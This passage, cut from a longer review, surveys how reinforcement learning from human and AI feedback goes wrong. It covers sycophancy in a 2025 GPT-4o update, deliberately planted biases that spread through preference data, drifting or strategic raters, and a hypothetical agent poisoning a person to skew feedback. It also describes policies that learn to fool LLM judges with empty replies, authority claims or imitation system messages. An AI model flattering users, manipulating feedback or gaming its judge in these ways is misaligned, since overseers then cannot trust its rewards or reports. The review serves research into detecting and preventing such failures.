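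Because the users were simulated, the experiment cannot show how many real people would reward such replies. The character notes also made the vulnerable users unusually easy to identify. In follow-up tests where half the users were vulnerable, the policy could also learn from subtler cues, though in some tests it told the two groups apart less well.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback to the earlier version on Monday.

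The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company calls this an early assessment and gives no figures for what each change contributed. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

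Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good and a small group of users liked the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the positive results, and it gave more weight to the results. But the user trial measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which is largely the kind of approval the new reward had trained the model to win. The trial was poor evidence against sycophancy because a sycophantic model would be expected to do well in it.

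### When a bias travels with quality

The raters in these cases approved things they should have rejected. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) describes how a policy can learn something unwanted even when every rater correctly picks the better completion. Developers usually take preference pairs from the policy's own completions, and a label records which completion is better but not why. If a policy's good completions also tend to contain some bias, raters will pick them for their quality, and the reward model may learn to favour the bias as well.

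To study this, they built a policy with that fault. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model so that, when a prompt contained "can you", it was about equally likely to give a helpful reply that kept mentioning "AI" or a poor, often harmful reply that did not mention it. They sampled four completions for each of 5,120 prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them, and paired the best with the worst.

The keyword appeared only in the preferred completion in 41.2% of the pairs, and only in the rejected one in 0.1%. When GPT-4.1 compared replies that differed mainly in whether they mentioned "AI", it chose the one without the word 79.4% of the time, so it did not favour the word itself. Twenty human raters produced a similar imbalance on 993 prompts, with the keyword only in the preferred completion 36.1% of the time and only in the rejected one 1.3% of the time.

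The team trained a reward model on these pairs, then trained the policy against it with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method. The share of completions that mentioned "AI" rose from 19% to 100%. DPO produced the same result. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N completions and keeps the one with the highest reward, raised the share from 20% to 60% when N was 16.

Very little of this came from the reward model scoring the keyword itself more highly. On pairs with otherwise similar content, it gave replies that mentioned "AI" an average of 5.84 points and the others 5.23, a gap of about 0.6. On the policy's own completions, the gap was about 8.5 points. The two comparisons used different text, so they only roughly separate the keyword's effect from that of answer quality. Still, most of the 8.5 points must reflect quality, so the keyword spread mainly because the good answers tended to contain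 it.

This explains why switching to an untainted reward model did not help. Hahm and colleagues tried four reward models built by other groups. All four usually scored a reply lower when "AI" was inserted into it, but best-of-N sampling with any of them still selected more and more completions with the keyword. Exposing the bias requires comparing a good reply that has the keyword with one that doesn't, and this policy rarely produced good replies without the keyword.

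Several variations help show which parts of the set-up matter:

| Variation | Share of completions with the bias |
|---|---|
| Biased completions only slightly better than the others | 11.0% → 33.2% (best of 16) |
| Biased and unbiased completions about equally good | No increase |
| Bias tied to quality on all prompts, with no trigger phrase | 45.4% → 97.2% (best of 16) |
| A clean 4-billion-parameter model, with a reward model trained on the tainted preferences | 10.0% → 21.4% (PPO) |
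| A clean 3-billion-parameter model, likewise | 11.0% → 15.0% (PPO) |

The clean models had no link between the keyword and quality, so they could only have picked up the habit from the preference data that the faulty policy had produced. The effect was much weaker in these models, but this result matters most when several parties train on the same preferences. In a separate test, the team added pairs with a biased winner to ordinary preference data, and amplification appeared once these pairs made up 5% of the set. Best-of-N sampling also amplified nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Tesla and Coca-Cola, and statements in favour of the AI's own survival.

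The team tried to detect the problem by looking for the two distinct kinds of completion that such a policy produces. For each of 200 prompts, they sampled 512 completions, took the model's internal representation of each, and tested whether the representations fell into two clusters that matched high and low reward. The test flagged 50 prompts for the faulty policy and 2 for an ordinary one. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was "can you", so the method could also help find a trigger. But only 44% of the flags were correct, and the test caught 56% of the prompts that contained the trigger. A reward model also separates good replies from bad ones when no bias is present, which probably caused many of the false alarms.

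Hahm and colleagues call mitigation an open problem because every method they tried either limited the gains in quality or failed to prevent the bias. They tested three reward models designed to resist reward hacking. With WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, the policy won over 90% of comparisons with the starting policy, but the bias reached 100%. InfoRM and RRM held the bias to at most 59% and 67%, but their policies won only 64% and 70% of comparisons. Repeatedly collecting new preferences from the improved policy and retraining the reward model suppressed the bias by the fifth round, but the gains in quality also slowed. A method that does not identify which feature is the bias has little basis for removing it and keeping the rest.

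The researchers deliberately linked bias to quality and made the link extreme, since some of the unbiased replies contained dangerous instructions. They leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training, and nobody has yet found one. The result for slightly better completions suggests that a natural link would not have to be strong to have an effect.

### Standards that move

Raters' standards often shift during long projects, although the experiments so far treat them as fixed. *Who Validates the Validators?* compares this criteria drift to the way teachers update a marking scheme as they discover common errors, and suggests that raters go back and regrade earlier work. Regrading is practical for a stack of essays, but in reinforcement learning the policy keeps changing. Raters may have to rethink their criteria whenever its completions change, while the reward model continues to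 train on the old labels.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) compared the criteria that people wrote before and after seeing a model's outputs. Afterwards, they were more inclined to add criteria about formatting and readability, and some of their earlier themes became less common. The paper raises the question of whether this is a real change of standards or a reaction to those particular outputs. One way to test this would be to show different outputs to two similar groups. If their new criteria differ, the policy's current behaviour is partly shaping the standard by which people will judge it.

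A model can also easily improve an answer's formatting and readability without improving its content. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators treated an answer's density and number of references as signs of quality, even when the references were irrelevant or not credible. They also merged separate criteria into a few general impressions, and they still disagreed in the third round, when the task was simpler. If raters reward references without checking them, training can reinforce invented ones, much like the statistics invented by Wen and colleagues' reading model.

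Drift in raters' standards makes progress hard to measure. If raters give a model's outputs an average of 5.0 in spring and 5.6 in autumn, the model may have improved, or the raters may have become more generous. To separate the two, *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) includes the same control idea in both waves of human ratings. If the control idea's score rises by 0.4, only 0.2 of the model's 0.6 gain counts as improvement. This correction assumes that standards shifted equally for every idea, and a single control item is a noisy measure of that shift. The project also fitted an LLM evaluator to the first wave of human scores, which preserved the raters' criteria from that time, just as a reward model preserves the criteria behind the labels it learns from.

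Tiredness can change a rater's labels within a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) followed people who each labelled 200 images in a row. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. The second person passed 8 of 10 attention checks, so occasional checks may miss gradual change. The researchers picked these people because they drifted, so the examples show what drift can look like but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

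*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) looked for signs of annotators labelling without paying attention. Three annotators labelled the sentiment of texts in batches, and the average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth or seventh batch. The trend was clear for two annotators and weaker for the third. Agreement between annotators fell most steeply in the same late batches.

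Fatigue would explain both changes, but a change in the mix of texts might too. If three labels are equally common and come in random order, the average run of identical labels is 1.5 labels long. If one label accounts for 60% of the texts and the others for 30% and 10%, the average is 1.85, even if no evaluator is tired. Including some of the same texts in both early and late batches would help separate the two explanations.

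The standard can also shift because different people are rating. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that judgements vary with culture, expertise and interface design, among other things. If a project replaces half its raters, its average standard may jump even though no individual has changed their mind. Open networks are especially exposed to this because participants come and go as they please, and some may leave because of how the policy behaves. If a chatbot becomes more flattering and the users who dislike flattery quit, the remaining feedback becomes more favourable to flattery. When raters regrade old completions, comparing only those who took part both times would show whether the standard shifted because people changed their minds or because the group changed.

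### Raters with something to gain

Honest raters can be misled, but other raters may have reasons to misreport their opinions. Some care about how the trained model behaves. For example, a company might want a shared assistant to recommend its products. Williams and colleagues list users who strategically encourage harmful behaviour among the likely sources of bad feedback.

A small group of biased raters can have a large effect on the trained policy. Suppose two replies are equally good, so honest raters split evenly, but one rater in ten always votes for the reply that names a certain brand. That reply then wins 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 55% of the comparisons, which gives it a reward about 0.2 higher under the Bradley–Terry model. RLHF usually subtracts from the reward a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model. The optimal policy then multiplies the starting odds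 between two completions by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap in reward. If the two replies start out equally likely and $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 0.2 makes the branded reply about 7.4 times as likely as the other. Training may stop well short of this optimum, but it still makes the policy favour the branded reply by far more than the 55–45 split in the votes.

Yang, Lyu and colleagues, in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, analyse a stronger attacker that can intercept and alter any comparison while the policy is learning. The attacker leaves comparisons of the behaviour it wants unchanged and alters the others so that all other behaviour appears worthless. The learner soon settles on the behaviour the attacker wants and seldom tries anything else, so the attacker needs to alter few further comparisons. The proposed defence keeps the learner exploring by raising its reward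 estimates by an amount that depends on how much the attacker can alter. This defence is proven to work only against attackers below a known limit. A single rater is much weaker than this attacker because they control only their own votes.

Other raters care only about their pay, and Wen and colleagues' scheme for the programming task shows how hard it is to reward honesty. Students who claimed certainty earned $9 if they were right and $1 if they were wrong. Those who claimed 75% confidence earned $4 or $2, and those who answered "unsure" always earned $2. Claiming certainty therefore had the highest expected pay whenever a student thought their answer was at least as likely to be right as wrong. At even odds, a student could expect $5 for claiming certainty and $2 for answering "unsure".

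The researchers knew this and wanted to discourage people from answering "unsure". They warn readers not to treat the confidence figures as true probabilities. They used the same scheme before and after RLHF, so it does not explain why false positives rose.

Under a proper scoring rule, raters maximise their expected pay by reporting their true beliefs. For example, if a rater reports probability $q$ that a program is correct, one such rule pays $9(1-(1-q)^2)$ dollars when it is correct and $9(1-q^2)$ when it is not. But a rater who reports 50% without reading the program still collects $6.75, so using this rule to motivate effort is expensive.

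It also needs a known right answer, which preferences do not have. Paying raters for agreeing with each other, the obvious substitute, penalises those with unusual tastes. If 70% of raters like detailed replies, someone who prefers brief ones will agree with a random colleague 30% of the time by answering honestly and 70% of the time by pretending to prefer detail. Paying per label instead rewards speed. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* warns that raters under time pressure fall back on superficial features, and recommends flagging unusually fast work and paying in ways that do not penalise careful thought.

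When raters care about the model, the organisers can discourage misreporting by changing how they combine the votes. A rule is strategyproof if no participant can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting. Averaging is not strategyproof. Suppose three participants want replies of 100, 200 and 600 words. The average is 300, but if the third participant claims to want 1,500, it becomes the 600 they wanted. The median is 200, however much the third participant exaggerates, and claiming to want fewer than 200 words would only move it further from their preference. The median is strategyproof if each participant has one favourite length and likes other lengths less the further they are from it.

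The median resists exaggeration because a wish for 600 words and a wish for 6,000 affect it equally, but for the same reason it gives no extra weight to a participant who sincerely needs the longer reply. Replies also differ in many ways besides length. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, when there are three or more possible outcomes and people may rank them in any order, every strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance either lets one participant dictate the result or rules out all but two outcomes in advance. Choosing a participant at random and following their wishes is strategyproof, but it doesn't produce a compromise.

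Strategyproofness also doesn't give evaluators a reason to read carefully, and it doesn't stop a saboteur, who can truthfully report a preference for a bad model. It also assumes that each person submits only one report. If the participant who wants 600 words registers three accounts, the five reports are 100, 200, 600, 600 and 600, and the median is 600. Where anyone can join, organisers would need to stop people from registering more than once before they could rely on a median.

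### Agents that interfere with each other's feedback

The party with something to gain might also be another AI system. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022) considers several people who each have an AI agent that learns what its person wants by watching what people do. An agent can then benefit from changing what another agent's person does, because this changes what the other agent learns and how it acts.

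In Ward's example, two people, each with their own agent, want different mixtures of two vaccines. Each person states a preference that everybody sees, and the agents then make the vaccines. One agent can poison the other agent's person, who then gives no feedback. The other agent never learns what its person wanted, so the final mixture can end up closer to what the first agent's person prefers.

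As a remedy, Ward proposes that designers give the agents a "shared value prior", the assumption that all people want similar things. An agent can then learn about what its own person wants from what the other person says, and it would lose that evidence by silencing the other person. An agent manipulates only if the influence is worth more to it than the information, so the assumption makes manipulation less attractive.

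The information is worth less as an agent becomes more certain of its own person's wishes. In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that the remedy is therefore temporary at best and relies on an assumption that may be false. Ward conceded both points and was not sure he endorsed the prior. He suggested keeping agents uncertain for longer, for example by modelling people's preferences as changing over time. He also lists another drawback: an agent that values information from other people might interrogate them to get it.

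He also proves that manipulation can make feedback worthless. If a manipulator can make a person behave in any way it chooses, and its choice does not depend on what the person wants, then the person's behaviour reveals nothing about their wishes. An observer who cannot rule out such manipulation also learns nothing about those wishes from the behaviour, even if no manipulation has taken place.

Ward's argument is theoretical and assumes agents that take into account how other agents will learn, which none of the experiments above tested for. A milder version would not require this. If one policy's completions shift the standards of raters whose labels go into a common pool, every other policy that trains on the pool is affected by the shift. The shared value prior would be least reliable among participants who want different things, such as the clients who disagree about the length of replies.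 Their agents would also have the most to gain from manipulation.

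## How automated judges are exploited

Human raters sometimes mistake a convincing wrong answer for a right one. LLM judges do this too, but they also accept some replies that contain no answer at all. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025).

The run used a 7-billion-parameter policy and a 72-billion-parameter judge. The judge saw the question, the completion and a reference answer, and its "yes" or "no" became a reward of 1 or 0. During training, the completions shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 other questions. For 94% of them, its entire reply was the same short phrase announcing a chain of reasoning. The judge marked about 90% of the policy's replies correct, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought training was going very well.

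### Replies with no content

To find out how common the problem was, the team tested a range of judges with ten replies that contained no answer. Some were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and the others were words or phrases that introduce a solution without giving one, in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The questions came from five test sets, ranging from school arithmetic to open-ended reasoning. Every acceptance was therefore a false positive.

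| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one reply on one test set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (the judge in the collapsed run) | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Zhao and colleagues summarise these rates as reaching 80%, which is about the average for the most easily fooled judge. Single combinations went higher.

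Larger judges were not reliably safer. In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model had the lowest false-positive rate, but it could barely grade at all. The rate rose at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest models solve the question themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the submitted answer.

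Results from removing the question from the judge's prompt give some support to this idea. The 72-billion-parameter judge's average rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended reasoning. A judge cannot solve a question it has not seen, so something else must cause the remaining errors. Open-ended answers are also often impossible to grade without the question, which limits how widely developers can use this fix.

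Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the 72-billion-parameter judge's average rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Repeated verdicts from one judge tend to share its mistakes, and different judges on a panel can also make the same mistakes.

A filter for known phrases would not help much either. The researchers searched 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar to the ones they already had and tried six of the results on GPT-4o. All six worked at least occasionally, and one worked on half of the arithmetic questions.

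Newer judges may be harder to fool. *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, by Xuanyi Lyu, Yuezhou Zhao and Qing Qin, includes tests of two judges released in 2026. One accepted a single meaningless symbol on 84.7% of maths problems but accepted almost no other empty reply. The other accepted each empty reply on at most 1.5% of problems. The prompt left out the question, so these rates are not directly comparable with those in the table.

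### Retraining a judge

Zhao and colleagues also trained a more robust judge called Master-RM. They began with 160,000 graded answers released by other researchers. They then had a language model work through 20,000 questions step by step, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labelled these fragments as wrong. None of the ten test replies appeared in the training data.

The 7-billion-parameter version accepted empty replies only 0.1% of the time on average, and at most 2.9% of the time for any one combination of reply and test set. It could still grade ordinary answers. Its agreement with human graders was 0.90, compared with 0.80 for the model it started from, as measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

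Most of the improvement came from the ordinary training data. An earlier judge, trained from the same base model on only the 160,000 graded answers, already had an average false-positive rate of 1.1%, down from 12.6%. The 20,000 fragments mainly helped with the worst cases, cutting the highest rate from 11.5% to 2.9%.

The tests of Master-RM used the same general kinds of reply that the team designed it to block, and nobody trained a policy against it. A policy in training could produce many other kinds of reply and would learn to repeat any that Master-RM wrongly accepted.

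*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examined rule-based verifiers for mathematics. These programs almost never accepted a wrong answer, but on average they rejected 14% of correct ones, often because of differences in format such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". The team therefore sent every answer that the program rejected to an LLM judge. A policy trained with an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model as the judge averaged 57.3 on a set of maths benchmarks, compared with 55.0 for a policy trained with the program alone.

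Fine-tuning the judge improved its grading. Among answers that the program had rejected, it recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were right. But after about 450 iterations of training against this judge, the reward jumped while the policy's real performance did not. The policy had learned to submit single symbols or long stretches of gibberish. Its best benchmark average was 55.6, hardly better than with the program alone. The program offered no protection because gibberish fails its check and then goes to the judge.

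Fine-tuning made the judge better at grading ordinary answers but easier to fool with some empty ones. For example, its acceptance rate for replies that opened with a claim of authority rose from 21.7% to 35.0%.

Huang and colleagues had much better results with xVerify, a judge that gives its verdict without writing any reasoning first. In their main tests, it accepted each class of empty reply at most 1.1% of the time. When they trained a policy against it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of what GPT-4o would have given. They suggest that a reply can steer a judge's written reasoning, so a judge that writes none is harder to manipulate. Different groups trained these judges in different ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. GPT-4o is also an imperfect reference because it accepts some empty replies.

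The ordinary judge in these experiments accepted meaningless symbols 23.6% of the time in the tests, yet the policy trained against it never exploited this. Huang and colleagues thought their policy might have been too weak to do so.

### Exposure and the first flaw a policy exploits

A policy can learn an exploit only if it happens to try it and the judge happens to accept it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the two rates:

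$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of completions in a training step, $\hat{p}$ is the share of the starting policy's completions that follow the pattern (its propensity), and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. If a step has 256 completions, 4% of them follow the pattern, and the judge accepts 60% of those, the exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.60 ≈ 6.1 rewarded completions a step. In the main experiments, the lowest exposure at which a policy exploited a pattern was 1.92.

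To test the idea, the team sorted empty replies into 14 patterns, including stray symbols, random characters, claims that the answer is correct, and instructions to the grader. They measured how often each judge accepted a typical example of each pattern on 471 maths problems. Their policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced such replies by itself in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, they would have averaged less than 0.03 rewarded completions a step.

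The researchers therefore taught the policy to produce empty replies by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with such replies. Each pattern of empty reply made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these amounts across three starting policies. This let them vary how often the policy produced a pattern without changing the pattern's false-positive rate, so they could separate the effects of the two.

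The experiment consisted of 36 GRPO runs of 300 steps each, with a single LLM judge as the only source of reward in each run. Twenty-four runs tested four judges on easy and hard problems, and nine tested three other judges on hard problems. The remaining three were controls whose policies had not seen any empty replies in fine-tuning. A pattern counted as exploited once its share of wrong but accepted completions had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

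Policies exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern they exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of these runs and the highest propensity in 2.

These 12 runs came from just three starting policies, so they are not fully independent. The team added six runs that each had its own starting policy and only two planted patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors pointed to different winners. Exposure was right in all six. Two of these runs, against the same judge, show how the factors trade off:

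| Run | Pattern | Share of completions | False-positive rate | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Exploited at step 60 |
| A | Claim that the answer is provable | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | Not exploited |
| B | Claim that the answer is provable | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Exploited at step 60 |
| B | Imitation system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | Not exploited |

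Auditing only the judge would have given the wrong answer in run A, as would auditing only the policy in run B.

The false-positive rate alone is still useful for predicting whether a policy will exploit a pattern at all. Lyu and colleagues found that it ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 93.7% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure and 50% for guessing. In practice, measuring propensity mainly helps in deciding which flaw to fix first.

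Exposure also helps explain the puzzle in Huang and colleagues' results. Lyu and colleagues tested the same two judges, a fine-tuned model and its base model. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but on hard problems policies exploited it in all three runs, and the base model in one of three. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone symbol on 63% of problems, against 13% for the base model. The base model had the same weakness, but in most runs it rewarded the exploit too rarely for policies to learn it.

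Policies exploited patterns with higher exposure sooner. The team's fitted formula predicts the first exploitation at about step $281/x^{1.03}$, where $x$ is the exposure, so doubling the exposure roughly halves the time. This gives step 43 for the pattern with an exposure of 6.1 and step 144 for the one with an exposure of 1.92. The six additional runs took 62% to 73% of the predicted time.

An exposure below 1.92 therefore does not guarantee safety. The runs lasted only 300 steps, and by the same formula a pattern with an exposure of about 0.94 would take hold just as they ended. Exposure also depends on batch size. With 4,096 completions a step, as in INTELLECT-2, the same policy and judge would have 16 times the exposure, but each rewarded completion would be a smaller part of the update. For larger runs, the share of all completions that follow the pattern and earn a reward may be a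 better guide. An exposure of 1.92 in a batch of 256 is a share of 0.75%. Nobody has tested which of the two figures applies to larger batches.

### Why exploitation needed hard prompts

In these experiments, policies exploited the judges only on hard problems, which the original model had solved in one or two of eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved in five to seven of eight attempts, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread.

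The reason lies in GRPO's advantage formula. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight, the mean reward is $q$, and each accepted completion has an advantage of

$$\hat{A} = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{7}\,q(1-q)}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

An exploit's advantage is 2.47 if it is the only accepted completion in its group of eight ($q = 1/8$), but only 0.54 if the judge also accepts five others ($q = 6/8$). These values use the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by 7 instead of 8. With the population standard deviation, they would be 2.65 and 0.58, and each success in a group with three successes in twelve would have an advantage of 1.73.

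Early in training, the judges that policies could fool accepted 19% to 23% of all completions on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. A successful exploit therefore received about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. These judges accepted 14.7% of the empty replies on both sets, so they were no easier to fool on hard problems.

If an exploit sometimes fails, its average advantage is positive only when the judge accepts it more often than a typical completion in the group. For example, a pattern with a 60% false-positive rate is well above average on hard problems, where the judge accepts about one completion in five. The same pattern is slightly below average on easy problems, where the judge accepts nearly two in three, so training tends to make it rarer there. In a secondary analysis, a score that accounts for this comparison ranked exploited patterns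 above unexploited ones 99.3% of the time.

Some training systems may make the problem worse. INTELLECT-2 and SAPO both discard completions with zero advantage, which removes groups in which every completion fails. If an LLM judge wrongly accepts one completion in such a group, the group stays in the batch and that completion is the only one rewarded. Leaving out hard prompts would avoid this, but it would also remove many of the problems the policy can learn most from.

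Lyu and colleagues also drew the hard and easy problems from different mixtures of two datasets, and did not train on problems from a single source. The way advantages are calculated makes difficulty the likely cause, but the experiment does not rule out other differences between the problems.

### Later exploits and patches

Exposure describes the policy at the start of training, so it is less useful for predicting what happens after the first exploit. In six runs, a second pattern took hold, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once the first exploit fills most of a group, the average reward rises close to that exploit's acceptance rate, so only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can then gain. In the runs with two planted patterns, the second pattern took over on three occasions, although its initial exposure was only 0.89 to 1.46.

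Blocking one exploit may therefore just lead the policy to another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs while automatically rejecting one pattern, and in every run the policy exploited a different pattern or the original winner. Blocking the original winner delayed the first exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps. Exposure correctly predicted the new winner in three of the four runs. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern only slightly more often than an average completion, so the policy gained little from using it.

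All of this evidence comes from one small policy, problems with whole-number answers, and 14 known patterns. Planted replies made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, far more than a policy would normally see, and 3% to 3.8% in the additional runs. None of the controls without planted replies exploited its judge. A larger planted amount was associated with more frequent exploitation, but the association fell just short of statistical significance.

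However, the controls do not show that exploitation requires planting. The 7-billion-parameter policies of Zhao and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues discovered their exploits without it. No one has tested whether measuring exposure would have predicted those exploits. In their main runs, Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 completions for each policy and set of problems, which would probably miss a pattern that a policy produces only once in 10,000 completions.

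### When the judge changes

An audit applies to one judge model and one prompt. If a provider replaces the model, its standard for ordinary answers can change along with its false-positive rates. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured this by having old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Some people expect newer judges to be stricter, but the results did not support this:

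| Change of judge | Change in average score, in standard deviations | Share of the top 30% of proposals that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, within the margin of error | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

Some of the turnover in the top 30% is probably chance, because the judges do not always give the same score twice.

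The newer Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, a problem the average does not show. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, and when the researchers asked it only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones, but its scores no longer reflected these differences. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the model still distinguished good work from bad when it scored code reviews. Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new version before relying on it, using about 200 scoring calls on a fixed set of examples from the same domain.

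The effect of such changes on GRPO depends on their form. If a new judge version adds the same amount to every score, the advantages stay the same because GRPO subtracts the group's mean, but only if that version scores the whole group. Suppose a group has twelve equally good completions, and half come from nodes whose new judge version scores one point higher. Those six score 6 and the others score 5, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. Training would then reinforce whatever distinguishes the upgraded nodes' completions from the others. With yes-or-no verdicts, greater leniency does not cancel out even when one version scores the whole group, because some answers that used to fail will now pass.

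A judge can also fail by giving nearly everything the same score. If each completion independently had a 93% chance of getting the usual score, all eight in a group would get it 56% of the time, and the policy would learn nothing from that group. In another 34% of groups, exactly one completion would get a different score. Its advantage would be 2.47 or −2.47 however small the difference in score, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

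Newer or larger judges are not always more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive sizes of Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax on four sets of human or expert judgements. Only two of the 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions showed a statistically reliable improvement, both between the Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The latest MiniMax release still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

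A developer can also cause drift by editing the judge's prompt. *Who Drifted* (2026) tests a way to tell whether the judge or the system it grades has changed. Its experiments create drift either by substituting a smaller judge model or by keeping the model but telling it to choose the lower of two scores when in doubt.

A judge that is never retrained can also become less accurate, because the completions it grades change as models improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on pairs of right and wrong answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. On maths problems, accuracy fell for every base model and training method they tried. Judges trained on the newer answers did better on the same test, by up to 7.6 percentage points, which suggests that the drop was not only due to stronger models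 making subtler mistakes. These judges also graded the older answers about as well as the original judges did.

These results favour retraining the judge as the policy improves, although the study measured accuracy on ordinary answers and did not train policies against the judges. Each retrained judge needs a new audit, because Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge shows that a judge can become more accurate on ordinary answers while becoming more likely to accept empty ones. The audit also has to measure the current policy's propensities, since the policy will have changed too. When models judge their peers' completions during training, both the judges and the policies can change at every step, and the models can collapse together.

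## How errors spread when machines share completions

A policy that trains only on its own completions must generate one that exploits a flaw in its judge before it can learn the exploit. If machines share completions, one machine can learn an exploit that another found by chance, or a habit that a participant planted on purpose. Sharing is meant to spread useful discoveries, but it also spreads exploits because each machine trains on whatever its evaluator rewards.

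### What sharing gains in SAPO

Amico and colleagues measured the benefit of SAPO by training eight copies of a 0.5-billion-parameter model for 2,000 rounds. One program generated new puzzles in nine areas, such as arithmetic, logic and calendar problems, and another checked the answers. In every round, each node trained on eight questions with eight completions each.

The experiments varied how many of the eight questions a node answered itself. In the half-and-half version, a node answered four and broadcast all 32 completions. It scored the other nodes' completions itself, dropped those with zero advantage, and drew four questions at random from the rest. It trained on the completions for those questions as if it had generated them.

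| Questions the node answered | Questions it borrowed | Total reward over all nodes and rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 561.79 |
| 6 | 2 | 854.43 |
| 4 | 4 | 1,093.31 |
| 2 | 6 | 945.87 |

Borrowing half of the completions raised the total reward by 94%, but borrowing three quarters raised it by only 68%, and the average reward swung up and down as nodes learned things and forgot them. Amico and colleagues suggest that good nodes were learning from the answers of worse ones, and that the nodes were taking more from the pool than they put in. With half borrowed, each node chose four questions from the 28 that the others had answered, whereas with three quarters borrowed it needed six and had at most 14 to choose from.

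Some of the gain may come from the filter rather than from sharing. A node that borrowed completions could replace those with zero advantage with useful ones, while a node working alone had to train on everything it produced. A fairer comparison would let the lone node answer extra questions and discard its zero-advantage completions too.

The open demonstration with thousands of volunteers gives some evidence on this point, because its nodes borrowed completions at random without filtering them. Models of the same 0.5-billion-parameter type still did better in the swarm than alone, and the difference was clear after about 175 rounds. A newer 0.6-billion-parameter model did about equally well either way, although Gensyn's *SAPO, Efficient LM Post-Training with Collective RL* describes the stronger models' gains as marginal. According to a notice in the *RL Swarm* repository, no official swarms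 are currently running.

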